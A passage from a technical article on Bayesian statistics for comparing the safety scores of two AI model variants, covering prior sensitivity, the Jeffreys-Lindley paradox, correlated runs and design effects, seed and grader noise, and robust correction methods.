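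In the worked example, where z was 2 and the Bayes factor was 1.34, the range of new Bayes factors can be calculated exactly, without simulation. If there is no difference, new values of z have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 90% of new Bayes factors lie between 0.20 and 1.24. If there is a difference, its size is uncertain, so new values of z vary more, with mean 1.92 and standard deviation 1.40, and 90% of new Bayes factors lie between 0.20 and about 1,050. Both ranges include 1, so neither hypothesis is dominant at the 90% level and the comparison is inconclusive.

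The second range is wider than the one in the earlier table, where the true difference was fixed at 0.2 standard deviations. A real developer doesn't know the true difference, so the wider range better reflects their uncertainty. It is still centred near the observed gap, so if chance made that gap too large, the simulated repetitions will tend to overstate the difference too. The procedure also reports the average of the simulated Bayes factors, but in this Gaussian example that average is infinite under the hypothesis of a difference, so the range is the part to use.

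Amendola and colleagues also use the Bayes factor's sampling distribution to reject any hypothesis under which the observed value would be rare. This can show that both hypotheses fit badly, which a Bayes factor alone cannot do. In one of their examples, which compared a straight line with a quadratic curve, a Bayes factor of exactly 1 was enough to reject the straight line, because data generated from a straight line would hardly ever support it so weakly.

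That step is risky for two variants on a small test. In the 100-item test, a Bayes factor of 1 corresponds to z = 1.84, and if there were no difference, 7% of samples would give a z at least that far from zero. This 7% is the two-sided p-value, and a p-value of that size is weak evidence of a difference. Jenkins and Peacock also noticed that a Bayes factor near 1 can be almost impossible under the simpler hypothesis, but they more carefully suggest asking whether the alternative was well chosen. In the worked example, the prior under H1 was set for differences of about 1 point and the observed difference was 0.4, so the prior width is the first thing to examine.

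## How much does the result depend on the prior?

The worked example used a prior width τ of 1 point, half the standard deviation σ, and gave a Bayes factor of 1.34. The next table keeps the data fixed (100 items, σ of 2 points, an observed gap of 0.4 points, z = 2) and changes only τ.

| τ/σ | τ in points | BF10 | Posterior mean of δ | Posterior standard deviation | Probability that A is safer, given a difference |
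|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.92 | 0.200 | 0.141 | 0.921 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.34 | 0.385 | 0.196 | 0.975 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.72 | 0.396 | 0.199 | 0.977 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.15 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.977 |

In the first row, the scores give odds of 1.9 to 1 that the variants differ, but in the last row the same scores give odds of 6.8 to 1 that they don't. The probability that A is safer stays between 0.92 and 0.98. A developer who only has to pick A or B can therefore mostly ignore τ, but one who wants to claim that the variants differ, or that they don't, cannot ignore it.

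### Why a wide prior counts against a difference

The evidence for H1 is the likelihood of the data averaged over all the differences that the prior allows. The observed gap fits reasonably well with any true difference within two standard errors of it, between 0 and 0.8 points. With τ at 1 point, 29% of the prior lies in that range. With τ at 10 points, only 3.2% does, and the rest is on differences that would make the observed gap unlikely. The share of the prior in that range and the Bayes factor both fall ninefold. Once τ is much larger than the standard error, each further doubling of τ halves BF10.

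The posterior for δ hardly moves because both priors are nearly flat between 0 and 0.8 points, and the data have already ruled out most of what lies outside. Pisano, Naiman and Priebe (2021), in *Occam Factor for Gaussian Models With Unknown Variance Structure*, use an identity that separates the two effects:

log evidence = log likelihood(δ) − log [posterior(δ) / prior(δ)]

At any value of δ, the evidence equals the likelihood times the prior density, divided by the posterior density. At δ = 0.4, the likelihood is 1.995 under either prior. Widening the prior barely changes the posterior density, from 2.03 to 2.00, but lowers the prior density from 0.368 to 0.040. The evidence therefore falls from 0.362 to 0.040, almost entirely because the prior density falls.

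### The Jeffreys-Lindley-Bartlett paradox

A significance test at the 5% level rejects "no difference" whenever z is beyond 1.96, regardless of the number of items, N. For the same z, the Bayes factor moves towards "no difference" as N grows. This conflict is called the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (Robert, 2013) gives an example with τ = σ and even prior odds. At z = 1.96 and N = 16,818, the test rejects "no difference" even though the posterior probability of "no difference" is 95%.

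Robert points out that the paradox has a second reading, in which the data stay fixed and the prior widens. The two readings are mathematically the same because N and τ enter the formula only through r = Nτ²/σ². A test with 10,000 items and τ/σ = 0.5 has the same r as the last row of the table, so z = 2 again gives 6.8 to 1 against a difference.

For a safety team, though, the two cases are quite different. With 10,000 items, z = 2 means a gap of 0.04 points, so the Bayes factor rightly favors H0, which predicts no gap, over an H1 that predicts a gap of about 1 point. With 100 items and a τ of 10 points, it favors H0 because the analyst chose an unrealistic prior for H1, one that puts about a third of its probability on differences larger than the entire 0-to-10 harm scale.

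Wagenmakers and Ly (2021), in *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, trace the first reading to Jeffreys's first paper on Bayesian tests, in 1935, and to a letter he wrote to the statistician Ronald Fisher the year before. Seismologists were keeping or dropping a term in a fitted curve depending on whether it exceeded an arbitrary multiple of its standard error, and Jeffreys wanted a justified rule. He came to think that no sensible measure of evidence could depend on that multiple alone. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) instead constructs priors that express complete indifference to the sample size, which removes the dependence on N that, by Jeffreys's argument, a Bayes factor should have.

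The paradox is also less alarming than it sounds, because z doesn't normally stay at 2 as a test grows. If the variants differ, z grows without limit and both methods eventually detect the difference, as Robert notes.

Wagenmakers and Ly show that the paradox appears whenever H0 concentrates its prior more tightly around zero than H1 does, even if H0 allows differences other than zero. Suppose that H0 allows tiny differences, with a standard deviation of 0.02 points, while H1 keeps its standard deviation of 1 point. If z stays at 2 while N grows, the odds in favour of H0 approach 50 to 1, the ratio of the two standard deviations, whereas they would grow without limit if H0 fixed the difference at exactly zero.

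### Flat priors and "fake evidence"

An analyst who has no idea how large the difference is may want a flat prior, with the same height c for every value of δ. Such a prior is improper (its total probability is infinite), so nothing determines c. The evidence for H1 in the worked example is then c, and BF10 = c/0.270. Setting c = 1 gives 3.7 to 1 in favor of a difference. If the grader had scored harm from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, c = 1 would have given 37 to 1 from the same transcripts.

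As τ grows without limit, BF10 goes to zero, so treating the flat prior as that limit doesn't make it usable. Robert sees no paradox in this, arguing that someone completely undecided about what the alternative predicts should not choose it. *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* (2025) similarly holds that Bartlett's result is a paradox only for people who think a diffuse prior represents ignorance.

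Martino and Llorente (2026), in *A note on the area under the likelihood and the fake evidence*, make the rule more precise. Diffuse priors are harmless for estimating a quantity but highly informative for choosing between hypotheses. When a prior is improper, they drop the arbitrary constant from the evidence and call the result the "fake evidence". It isn't a probability of the data, but ratios of it are meaningful when both hypotheses contain the same parameter with the same improper prior, because the constant cancels. In one of their examples, as the prior on a mean widens, the evidence for every hypothesis approaches zero, but the ratio between the evidence for two noise levels approaches a fixed value.

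A flat prior on δ is fine for comparing two values of σ. It fails for comparing "difference" with "no difference" because δ appears only in H1. The usual blanket ban on improper priors is therefore too broad, but knowing this doesn't help in choosing τ.

### Default priors for regression

Statisticians have developed several default priors for analysts who don't want to choose a width themselves. Most build on Arnold Zellner's g-prior. For a regression with coefficients β, noise variance σ² and a matrix X of regressors (the explanatory variables), it is

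β ~ N(0, g·σ²·(XᵀX)⁻¹)

In the paired comparison, X is a single column of N ones, so a g-prior gives δ a variance of gσ²/N. This equals τ² when g = r. The prior used so far is therefore a g-prior, and choosing g is the same as choosing τ.

*Mixtures of g Priors for Bayesian Variable Selection* (Liang, Paulo and colleagues, 2008) reviews the usual choices of prior. The unit-information prior sets g to the number of observations, n, so that it carries as much information as one observation. In the paired comparison this means τ = σ, which gives a Bayes factor of 0.72 (third row of the table).

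When σ is unknown, any fixed g has a second problem, which Liang and colleagues call the information paradox. As the fit of a regression with p regressors becomes perfect, the Bayes factor in its favour should grow without limit, but it levels off at (1 + g)^((n−p−1)/2). With five observations, one regressor and g = 5, this ceiling is about 15 to 1. With 100 observations and g = 100, it is around 10⁹⁸, so the Bayes factor from a 100-item test will never reach it.

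Mixtures of g-priors avoid the ceiling by giving g a prior distribution. The best known is the Zellner-Siow prior, often called Jeffreys-Zellner-Siow when the test concerns a single mean. It gives δ/σ a Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with much heavier tails than a Gaussian. In the worked example, it yields a BF10 of 0.56.

An intrinsic prior is a proper prior derived from an improper one. The idea came from a method that uses part of the data, called a training sample, to make the prior proper and the rest to compute the Bayes factor. *Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors* (2017) lists training samples among the remedies for Bartlett's problem. A developer with 100 items may not want to use 20 of them to make the prior proper.

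With one regressor and equal noise under both hypotheses, the intrinsic Bayes factor has the same formula as the Bayes factor with g = n. All the default priors are scaled to a difference of around one σ, so they give roughly similar results for two variants. That difference is far too large for most safety comparisons, such as the earlier one between failure rates of 10% and 15% (0.11σ). Under a default prior, such a small gap will too often produce evidence for equality.

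### When the number of regressors grows

The choice between default priors matters more when a hypothesis has many parameters. In *Consistency of Bayes factors for linear models*, Moreno, Serrano-Pérez and Torres-Ruiz (2025) compare a regression on p regressors with an intercept-only model. They ask which priors make the Bayes factor consistent, meaning that it converges on the true hypothesis as the sample size n grows.

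If the number of parameters p grows more slowly than the sample size n, the Zellner-Siow prior, the g = n prior, two intrinsic priors and Bayarri and colleagues' truncated mixture are all consistent. Cui and George's prior is not, because its distribution for g does not depend on n, so the differences expected under H1 shrink as fast as the standard error. With one parameter and known noise, an exact tie under this prior gives a Bayes factor of 1.5 to 1 in favor of no difference, whether the test has 100 items or a million.

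Moreno and colleagues also report that a mixture prior from Liang and colleagues, which does widen with n, is inconsistent. That result looks wrong. Their proof assumes that the share of variance explained by useless regressors shrinks as 1/n², but it shrinks as 1/n, and at that rate their lower bound goes to zero. In the one-parameter case with known noise, a tie under this prior gives a Bayes factor of √n + 1 to 1 in favor of no difference, which is 11 to 1 with 100 items and 101 to 1 with 10,000.

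If the number of regressors p grows in proportion to the number of observations n, every prior studied fails for some true regressions. This could happen in a safety analysis that gives every scenario its own A–B difference but runs each scenario only a few times. The g = n prior does worst. It eventually chooses the intercept-only hypothesis whatever the truth, because its penalty per regressor keeps growing while the amount of data per regressor does not.

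The other priors fail only when the true regression is too close to the intercept-only one. By the paper's formulas, with two observations per regressor, the recommended intrinsic prior fails at distances below 0.37 on the paper's scale, and the Zellner-Siow prior fails at distances below 1.72. With ten observations per regressor, these limits fall to 0.18 and 0.30.

For moderate samples, Moreno and colleagues plotted the posterior probability of the intercept-only hypothesis against the fit of the regression. The curves for the different priors nearly coincide when there are few regressors. When there are many, the Zellner-Siow and g = n priors favour the simpler hypothesis much more, and their curves jump from almost 0 to almost 1 over a narrow range of fits. The curves for the intrinsic and truncated priors change more gradually. They recommend an intrinsic prior, which is sensible for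 large regressions, but the choice matters little for two variants and one δ. *Posterior Model Consistency in Variable Selection as the Model Dimension Grows* (2015) adds that, with many candidate hypotheses, consistency also depends on their prior probabilities.

### Can calibration remove the prior?

Amendola and colleagues judge a Bayes factor by its sampling distribution, partly to remove the effect of very wide priors. In their example of that effect, the data clearly follow a sloping line, but the Bayes factor favours a flat line by about 130 to 1 when the prior on the slope has a width of a million. It favours the sloping line only when the width is below about 7,000.

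They also analysed 557 supernovae, comparing the standard account of dark energy with one that has an extra free parameter. Making the priors ten times wider raised the Bayes factor for the standard account from 1.5 to 8.6. Under their method, the two accounts remain similarly well supported with either prior, because widening an already wide prior shifts the observed log Bayes factor and its sampling distribution by the same amount.

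In the two-variant comparison, the prior does not affect the result. The Bayes factor rises with z² for any τ, so testing "no difference" this way always gives the two-sided p-value, which is 4.6% at z = 2 in every row of the table. The drawback is that the result, like any p-value, does not account for the number of items and no longer describes odds.

Amendola and colleagues propose replacing the odds with the ratio of the probability densities that the two hypotheses give to the observed Bayes factor. In their supernova example, they fixed the extra parameter at its best-fitting value. Doing the same with δ gives 3.7 to 1 in favour of a difference at z = 2. But because δ is fitted to the data, the ratio never favours "no difference" by more than 1.14 to 1, even when the scores are close, for any z and any number of items, so it would not help a developer who needs to show that a cheaper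 variant is as safe as the original.

### Setting the prior width from past variants

A developer who has run the same suite on earlier variants can estimate how large the differences usually are. The observed gaps are more spread out than the true ones, because each includes sampling noise, so the noise has to come off:

τ² ≈ average squared gap − average squared standard error

Suppose the gaps in 12 earlier pairs had a root mean square of 0.5 points, and each gap had a standard error of 0.2 points. Then τ² = 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21, so τ is 0.46 points. For the worked example, this gives r = 5.25 and a BF10 of 2.1.

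Twelve pairs give only a rough estimate of τ. The average squared gap has a relative error of about √(2/12), or 41%, which puts τ between 0.33 and 0.56 points. But the Bayes factor only varies from 2.0 to 2.2 over that range, so even a rough record of past differences is much better than a default prior.

Deciding which past pairs are relevant is harder. Successive checkpoints of one system probably differ less than products from rival companies, so a prior built from one group would be wrong for the other. Pairs that share a variant also aren't independent, so 12 of them may provide less information than 12 separate comparisons. τ describes the size of a difference given that there is one. If half the past pairs were really equal, the typical squared difference among the other half was 0.42, which raises τ to 0.65 points and lowers BF10 to 1.8.

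The closest method in the regression literature is what Liang and colleagues call global empirical Bayes, which uses the current data to estimate one g across all the hypotheses being compared. A developer with a record of past variants can instead set τ before seeing the new scores.

Liang and colleagues also describe a local version, which picks the g that makes the current data most probable under H1. When σ is known, this sets r to z² − 1, or to zero if z² is below 1. At z = 2, it gives a τ of 0.35 points and a BF10 of 2.24, the highest that any Gaussian prior centred on zero can produce from these scores. A Bayes factor computed this way can't fall below 1, so it can never support equality. If there is no difference, this Bayes factor exceeds 3 in 2.9% of tests, compared with 1.7% when τ is fixed at 1 point. The 2.9% rate stays the same with more items, while the rate with a fixed τ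 falls to 0.5% at 1,000 items.

Someone who picks τ after seeing the scores can push the result much further toward "no difference" than toward a difference. At z = 2, no τ gives a Bayes factor above 2.24 to 1 for a difference, but a τ of 10 points gives 6.8 to 1 against one, and a larger τ gives more. A developer who hopes to report that a change did no harm to safety therefore has the most to gain from a wide prior, and a reader of such a report should check what τ the developer used and when they chose it.

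## What happens when the analysis leaves out sources of noise?

The results so far assume that the analyst knows how noisy the scores are, but analysts often don't. They may treat 20 runs of one scenario as if they were 20 different scenarios, or credit a training method for a result that was due to luck in a single training run. The standard error is then too small, and the Bayes factor can strongly favour a difference that doesn't exist.

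### When both hypotheses are wrong

The economists Smets and Wouters once compared nine versions of a model of the economy, and one version had a posterior probability of 0.99. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, checked that result with a bootstrap. They built 1,000 new datasets by resampling blocks of the original time series, then recomputed the probabilities for each. In a large share of the resamples, a different version had a probability above 0.9. One version exceeded 0.99 in 35% of the resamples, but it was not always the same one, and five different versions reached that level in total.

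The same thing happened in a brain-imaging study, whose published analysis gave a probability of 1.00 that sound enters a speech network through one particular region. When Oelrich and colleagues resampled the 25 subjects, some resamples gave conclusive evidence for another region, and few gave weak evidence.

Resampling overstates the problem somewhat, because it adds noise to data that are already noisy. For two equally safe variants, z has a variance of 1 over fresh samples but 2 over resamples. Even so, sampling noise alone should rarely produce such strong contradictions. If one of two hypotheses is correct, including its prior and its noise model, the data will favour the other by 99 to 1 or more in at most one sample in 99.

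To find the cause, Oelrich and colleagues derived the sampling variance of the log Bayes factor for two Gaussian regressions that may both be wrong. Both hypotheses use a g-prior and assume a noise variance of σ², but the true noise variance is σ*². Writing D for the ratio σ*²/σ², the result is

**variance of ln BF = D · ‖μ̂₁ − μ̂₂‖²/σ² + ½ D² · ‖H₁ − H₂‖²**

Here μ̂₁ and μ̂₂ are the fits that the two hypotheses would give to noise-free data. The distance between them measures how differently the hypotheses explain the same data. The formula doesn't include how far either hypothesis is from the truth, although two badly wrong hypotheses can differ more from each other.

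H₁ and H₂ are the matrices that turn the data into fitted values. Apart from a factor for the prior, ‖H₁ − H₂‖² is the number of degrees of freedom that the hypotheses don't share. Shared parameters cancel, as the slope did when Katakami and colleagues compared two straight lines.

The variance ratio D equals 1 when the analyst assumes the correct amount of noise. When the true noise is larger than assumed, D multiplies one term and D² multiplies the other.

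For two variants, H0 has no parameters and H1 has only δ. The fits then differ by δ·r/(1 + r) on every item, and the unshared degrees of freedom come to (r/(1 + r))². Substituting these gives

variance of ln BF10 = (r/(1 + r))² · (D² + 2λD)/2

With D = 1, this is the earlier formula for a correct model. The mean also changes, becoming −½ ln(1 + r) + ½(D + λ) · r/(1 + r). Underestimating the noise therefore makes the Bayes factor more variable and shifts it towards favouring a difference.

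The theorem assumes independent errors, but the lemma used to prove it holds for any pattern of correlation. When the evidence is an average of N differences, D is the true variance of that average divided by σ²/N, the variance the analyst assumed.

### Twenty runs of each scenario

Suppose that a safety test has 25 scenarios and that each variant attempts each scenario 20 times. Pairing the runs gives 500 differences, each of which is a sum:

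difference = δ + scenario effect + run noise

The scenario effect is how much more a particular scenario tempts B than A, compared with the average gap δ. All 20 differences from one scenario share it, so they are correlated. If it accounts for 30% of the variance σ² of a single difference, the correlation ρ is 0.3, and the average of all 500 differences has a variance of

0.3σ²/25 + 0.7σ²/500 = 0.0134σ²

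An analyst who treats the 500 differences as independent calculates the variance of their mean as σ²/500 = 0.002σ², which is too small by a factor of 6.7. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. With m runs per scenario, it equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, here 1 + 19 × 0.3. The 500 differences therefore carry as much information as 500/6.7, or about 75, independent ones.

Suppose that A and B are equally safe on average, and that τ/σ is 0.5 as before. The analyst's r is 500 × 0.25 = 125. For BF10 to exceed 10, z² must exceed (ln 10 + ½ ln 126) · 2 · 126/125 = 9.52, so |z| must exceed 3.08. With independent differences, that would happen in 0.2% of samples. But the true standard deviation of z is √6.7 = 2.59, so the threshold is only 1.19 standard deviations from zero and 23% of samples pass it. The average log Bayes factor rises from −1.92 to 0.91, so on average it wrongly favours a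 difference between A and B.

More runs of the same 25 scenarios make the error more common:

| Runs per scenario | Differences | Design effect | Effective number | BF10 above 10 with no true difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1 | 25 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 125 | 2.2 | 57 | 5% |
| 20 | 500 | 6.7 | 75 | 23% |
| 100 | 2,500 | 30.7 | 81 | 55% |

With the correct standard error, the last column would be about 0.5% in every row. The effective number of independent differences cannot exceed 25/0.3, or about 83, however many runs are added per scenario. Spreading the same 500 runs over 100 scenarios, with five runs each, would raise the effective number to about 227.

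The correction can reverse the conclusion from a single test. Let σ be 2 points and τ 1 point, and suppose that B scored 0.268 points worse than A over the 500 pairs:

| | Treated as independent | Corrected for scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.089 points | 0.23 points |
| z | 3.0 | 1.16 |
| For or against a difference | 7.7 to 1 for | 2.3 to 1 against |
| Odds that A is safer, given a difference | about 710 to 1 | about 7 to 1 |

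A developer who only wants to pick the safer variant is affected too. A is still the better choice, but with much less certainty.

### These scenarios, or others like them

The 23% of samples are errors only if the claim is about scenarios in general. A and B do behave differently on these 25 scenarios, because the scenario effects rarely average out to exactly zero. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates "benchmark accuracy", performance on the exact questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", performance across the wider set of similar questions. NIST notes that two systems may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

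A claim about a training recipe is wider still. A recipe is the data and method used to produce a variant, and training twice with the same recipe but a different random seed gives two variants that don't behave identically. Suppose that a new seed typically changes a variant's true average score by 0.1σ, or 0.2 points. With one training run per recipe, this adds 2 × 0.01σ² = 0.02σ² to the variance of the gap. For an analyst who treats the 500 differences as independent, the three claims compare as follows:

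| Claim | Noise that counts | D | BF10 above 10 if there is no such difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B differ on these 25 scenarios | Runs | 0.7 | 0.02% |
| A and B differ on scenarios of this kind | Runs, scenarios | 6.7 | 23% |
| The two recipes differ | Runs, scenarios, seeds | 16.7 | 45% |

The simple analysis is slightly too cautious for claims about only the scenarios in the test. NIST likewise finds that the simple method gives needlessly wide intervals for benchmark accuracy. Claims this narrow are enough when the items themselves are what matters. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving test whose questions are public. Safety tests for agents are rarely like that, because users will bring situations that the test didn't contain. For claims about that wider range of situations, the corrected calculation treats the test scenarios as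 a random sample, although designers usually pick them by hand, and it can't account for kinds of risk that nobody thought to include.

Adding scenarios doesn't reduce seed noise. If an analyst corrects for scenarios but ignores seeds when comparing two recipes that are equally safe on average, BF10 exceeds 10 in 7% of tests with 25 scenarios and in 43% with 250. The rate rises because more scenarios shrink the standard error but don't change the chance difference between the two training runs.

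### How large the missing noise is

The correlation of 0.3 in the example is an assumption, but Wang's measurements show which values are plausible. He used more than 100,000 pairs of language models to split the variance of paired differences into two parts, one from randomness in the answers and one from the choice of questions. The share from the choice of questions is ρ, the correlation between repeated runs of the same question.

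On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the questions was typically less than half of the standard error from the answers, so ρ was below 0.2. With 20 runs per item, the design effect would be at most 4.8. In a comparison of two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, the standard error from the questions was about a sixth of the standard error from the answers, which gives a ρ of 0.03 and a design effect of 1.5. But on CRUXEval, a coding test, the questions contributed more noise than the answers when Wang used a low temperature (a setting that makes answers less random), so ρ was above 0.5 and the design effect would be more than 10. These tests all have correct answers, and the pattern may differ for safety scenarios.

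Rerunning a model can change its score on a small test by several points. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-language AI systems, gives results from three runs of each system on each benchmark. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point. On a test with 100 questions, however, the standard deviation between runs averaged 3.1 points and reached 4.2. If two variants each have a standard deviation of 3.1 points, the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 4.4 points, even on the same questions.

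Items that share a template or a source text can be as closely related as runs of one scenario. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured this on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions in ten languages each. Accounting for the translations multiplied the standard error by 1.88, a design effect of 3.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of one question. On DROP, where many questions concern the same passage, the standard error was 3.05 times as large and the design effect about 9. These figures are for the scores of single systems. Score differences between two variants may be less correlated across related items, because pairing removes the difficulty common to both variants.

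Graders are another source of noise. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three AI judges rate 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judging prompt accounted for less than 0.5% by itself, but its interaction with the choice of judge accounted for 12.4%. In Messing's safety and political-ideology applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the usual variance estimates were too small by a factor of about 4.5 to 11.

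Those ratios are also for single scores. If the same judge grades both variants, its overall strictness cancels out of the difference between their scores, but any tendency to be stricter with one variant remains. Messing's method doesn't yet measure that tendency separately.

Some leaderboards understate the noise even more than the analyst in the example does, because they count only the variation between reruns and ignore the choice of tasks. Messing reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents on 89 command-line tasks. Its published intervals reflect only the variation between reruns, and they separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring systems. None of the pairs remained separate after Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and for the software that connects a system to its tools.

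Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) report in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* that they spent several weeks comparing ways to fine-tune a system to reason in Greek before measuring seed noise. They then trained the same configuration three times, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights of the fine-tuning layers and the order of the data. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, which they put at roughly twice the error from sampling 1,000 test items. The range of 7.7 points was larger than every difference between recipes that they had been trying to explain.

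Three seeds give only a rough estimate, though. If seed effects were Gaussian, a 95% interval for their standard deviation would run from 2.3 to 28 points. The effects may not be Gaussian, since two of the runs nearly agreed and the third collapsed.

The amount of seed noise on one measure is a poor guide to the amount on another. All three of these variants reasoned in Greek equally consistently but differed in accuracy. Wang compared pairs of training seeds on several tests and found significant differences on one test more often than chance would produce, and on another less often. A developer who wants to know how much the seed affects a particular safety score has to measure the effect on that score.

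### Better standard errors

Miller, who works at Anthropic, set out the basic corrections in 2024, and much of the later work builds on them. He recommends comparing two systems on the same questions, computing the standard error from the question-by-question differences, and clustering it when questions are related. Clustering by scenario starts with a total for each scenario, which is the sum of its differences' deviations from the overall average difference. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared totals, divided by the number of differences. Positive correlation within scenarios makes these totals larger, which increases the standard error.

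When every scenario has the same number of runs, the analyst can get almost the same answer more simply by averaging the 20 differences in each scenario and treating the 25 averages as the data. In the example, these averages have a standard deviation of 1.16 points, so the standard error is 1.16/√25, or 0.23 points. The earlier formulas then apply with N = 25 and 1.16 in place of σ, while τ stays at 1 point.

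This correction takes no extra computation, but a standard error estimated from 25 averages has a relative error of about 1/√48, or 14%. The correction also can't recover information that the test didn't collect. A developer who finds that 500 runs gave only as much information as 75 independent runs needs more scenarios.

Miller warns against lowering a model's sampling temperature to make scores steadier, because this can turn noise between runs into noise between questions, which repeated runs can't remove. In his example of a true-or-false test, setting the temperature to zero triples the variance between questions.

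Comparing a system with itself is a useful check, but it doesn't show whether an analysis has wrongly treated paraphrases of one question as independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a comparison, in which any apparent difference must be noise. Its analysis also resamples whole questions to account for the correlation between paraphrases. An analyst who skipped that step could still pass the self-comparison, because two copies of one system respond to each question in the same way on average. The differences between them therefore don't vary systematically by question and aren't correlated across paraphrases of the same question.

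### Random effects, more judges and more seeds

Averaging by scenario becomes awkward when scenarios have unequal numbers of runs, or when items share both a scenario and a template. A random-effects analysis instead gives each scenario and each template its own unknown shift and estimates the typical size of these shifts. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows that such an analysis reproduces Miller's paired and clustered standard errors when there are two systems. For a Bayes factor, H0 and H1 should contain the same random effects and differ only in δ. Otherwise the Bayes factor would compare their assumptions about noise as well as their claims about safety.

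Modeling these sources of noise requires more assumptions. NIST finds that random-effects analyses of benchmark scores often give narrower intervals than simple averages, if the models fit the data well. With few scenarios or templates, the data provide little information about how much scores shift between them, so the result depends heavily on the prior for the size of those shifts.

Before paying for extra judges, Messing estimated how much they would reduce grader noise. On the AILuminate items, three judges and three prompt wordings would reduce the standard error of a score by 49%, at nine times the cost. A design with five wordings and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as the original and reduce the standard error by only 5% more.

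Seed variation takes the most compute to measure, because each seed requires another training run. By the standard formula that Kirouane and Petrocheilos used, detecting their largest effect of 6.3 points with 90% power would take about 11 seeds per recipe, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. They didn't have the resources for either. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes a substitute that needs less compute, the variation among the last few checkpoints of one training run. But those checkpoints all share a seed, so they can't show whether another seed would have led to a collapse. A developer with one training run per recipe can still compare the two resulting variants, but should say that the result applies only to those variants.

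### When the missing noise is unknown

These corrections require the analyst to know what is missing. Two other methods try to limit the damage without that knowledge.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated data in which about half of the points lay exactly on a flat line and the rest were scattered around it. The hypotheses assumed equal noise at every point. As the sample grew, Bayesian model selection favoured increasingly complicated curves, although the flat line was correct. A safety suite in which both variants pass most items also has many noise-free points. These points don't cause this problem when δ is the only parameter, but they could mislead an analyst who tries to explain the gap between the variants from many features of the scenarios.

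Their remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power below 1, called the learning rate, so each data point counts for less. In the Gaussian formula for two variants, a learning rate of 1/D has the same effect as replacing N with N/D. A rate of 0.15 would therefore turn the 7.7 to 1 for a difference into the corrected 2.3 to 1 against. Their method, SafeBayes, estimates the rate from the data. In their simulations it did much better than standard Bayes when the hypotheses were wrong about the noise, and hardly worse when one of them was right.

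Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, instead use a method called bagging. They resample the data about 100 times, compute the posterior probability of each hypothesis for every resample, and report the average. (This is Jeffrey Miller, not the author of the paper on error bars.)

They prove that if two wrong hypotheses fit equally well, the usual posterior probability of either one ends up near 0 or near 1 as the data grow, with equal chance. The bagged probability doesn't jump to an extreme in this way, and it settles at one half if the resamples are much smaller than the dataset. When one hypothesis fits better by two standard deviations of the log likelihood ratio, the usual analysis still becomes nearly certain of the worse one in about one large sample in 44. Bagging gives the worse one a probability above 90% in about one sample in 2,000,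 by their formula. (Their text gives a rarer 7 in 100,000.)

Bagging makes the analysis slightly less decisive when one of the hypotheses is right. It takes little computation for two variants, because each Bayes factor is one line of arithmetic. For N items, the default resample size is N^0.95, or 79 items out of 100. When the hypotheses are likely to be badly wrong, the suggested size is N^0.75, or 32 items out of 100.

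In the example with 25 scenarios, bagging helps less than correcting the standard error. At even prior odds, the uncorrected analysis gave an 89% posterior probability of a difference. Bagging, which here averages over resamples of 25 whole scenarios, lowers this to 67%, while correcting the standard error lowers it to 30%. Bagging helps less because it applies the same formula, which understates the uncertainty, to each resample. An analyst who knows that runs share a scenario should correct for that directly and use bagging, if at all, for any noise the correction misses.

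An earlier paper by Huggins and Miller, *Robust Inference and Model Criticism Using Bagged Posteriors* (2019), gives a way to check whether an analysis has missed something. The check compares the widths of the usual and bagged posteriors using an index that is near 0 when the analysis models the noise correctly. They treat values above 0.3 as a warning. In the example, resampling whole scenarios gives about 0.74, well above that threshold. Resampling the 500 differences one by one gives about 0, because it breaks up the groups that cause the problem. The check therefore works only if the analyst already suspects that runs of the same scenario should be grouped.

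## Do the Gaussian results hold for pass-or-fail safety tests?

The worked example scored harm from 0 to 10, but many safety tests record only whether a variant passed or failed each item. The Gaussian formulas work well for these tests when both variants fail fairly often. When failures are rare, the formulas become inaccurate, and an exact calculation shows that the Bayes factor depends heavily on what the analyst assumed about failure rates.

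### Frequent and rare failures

If a variant fails each of N independent items with probability θ, the number of failures has a binomial distribution with mean Nθ and standard deviation √(Nθ(1 − θ)). By the central limit theorem, this distribution approaches a Gaussian as N grows. With 100 items and a failure rate of 14%, the count is usually between 10 and 18, and a Gaussian describes it well. With 25 items and a failure rate of 4%, the average is one failure and 36% of samples contain none. A Gaussian describes this distribution poorly because most of it is close to zero and it has a tail only on the right.

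Rare failures also make the noise hard to estimate. For pass-or-fail scores, the standard error is calculated from the observed failure rate, so a variant that fails no tests has an estimated standard error of zero. The Gaussian formula then treats its failure rate as known to be exactly 0%.

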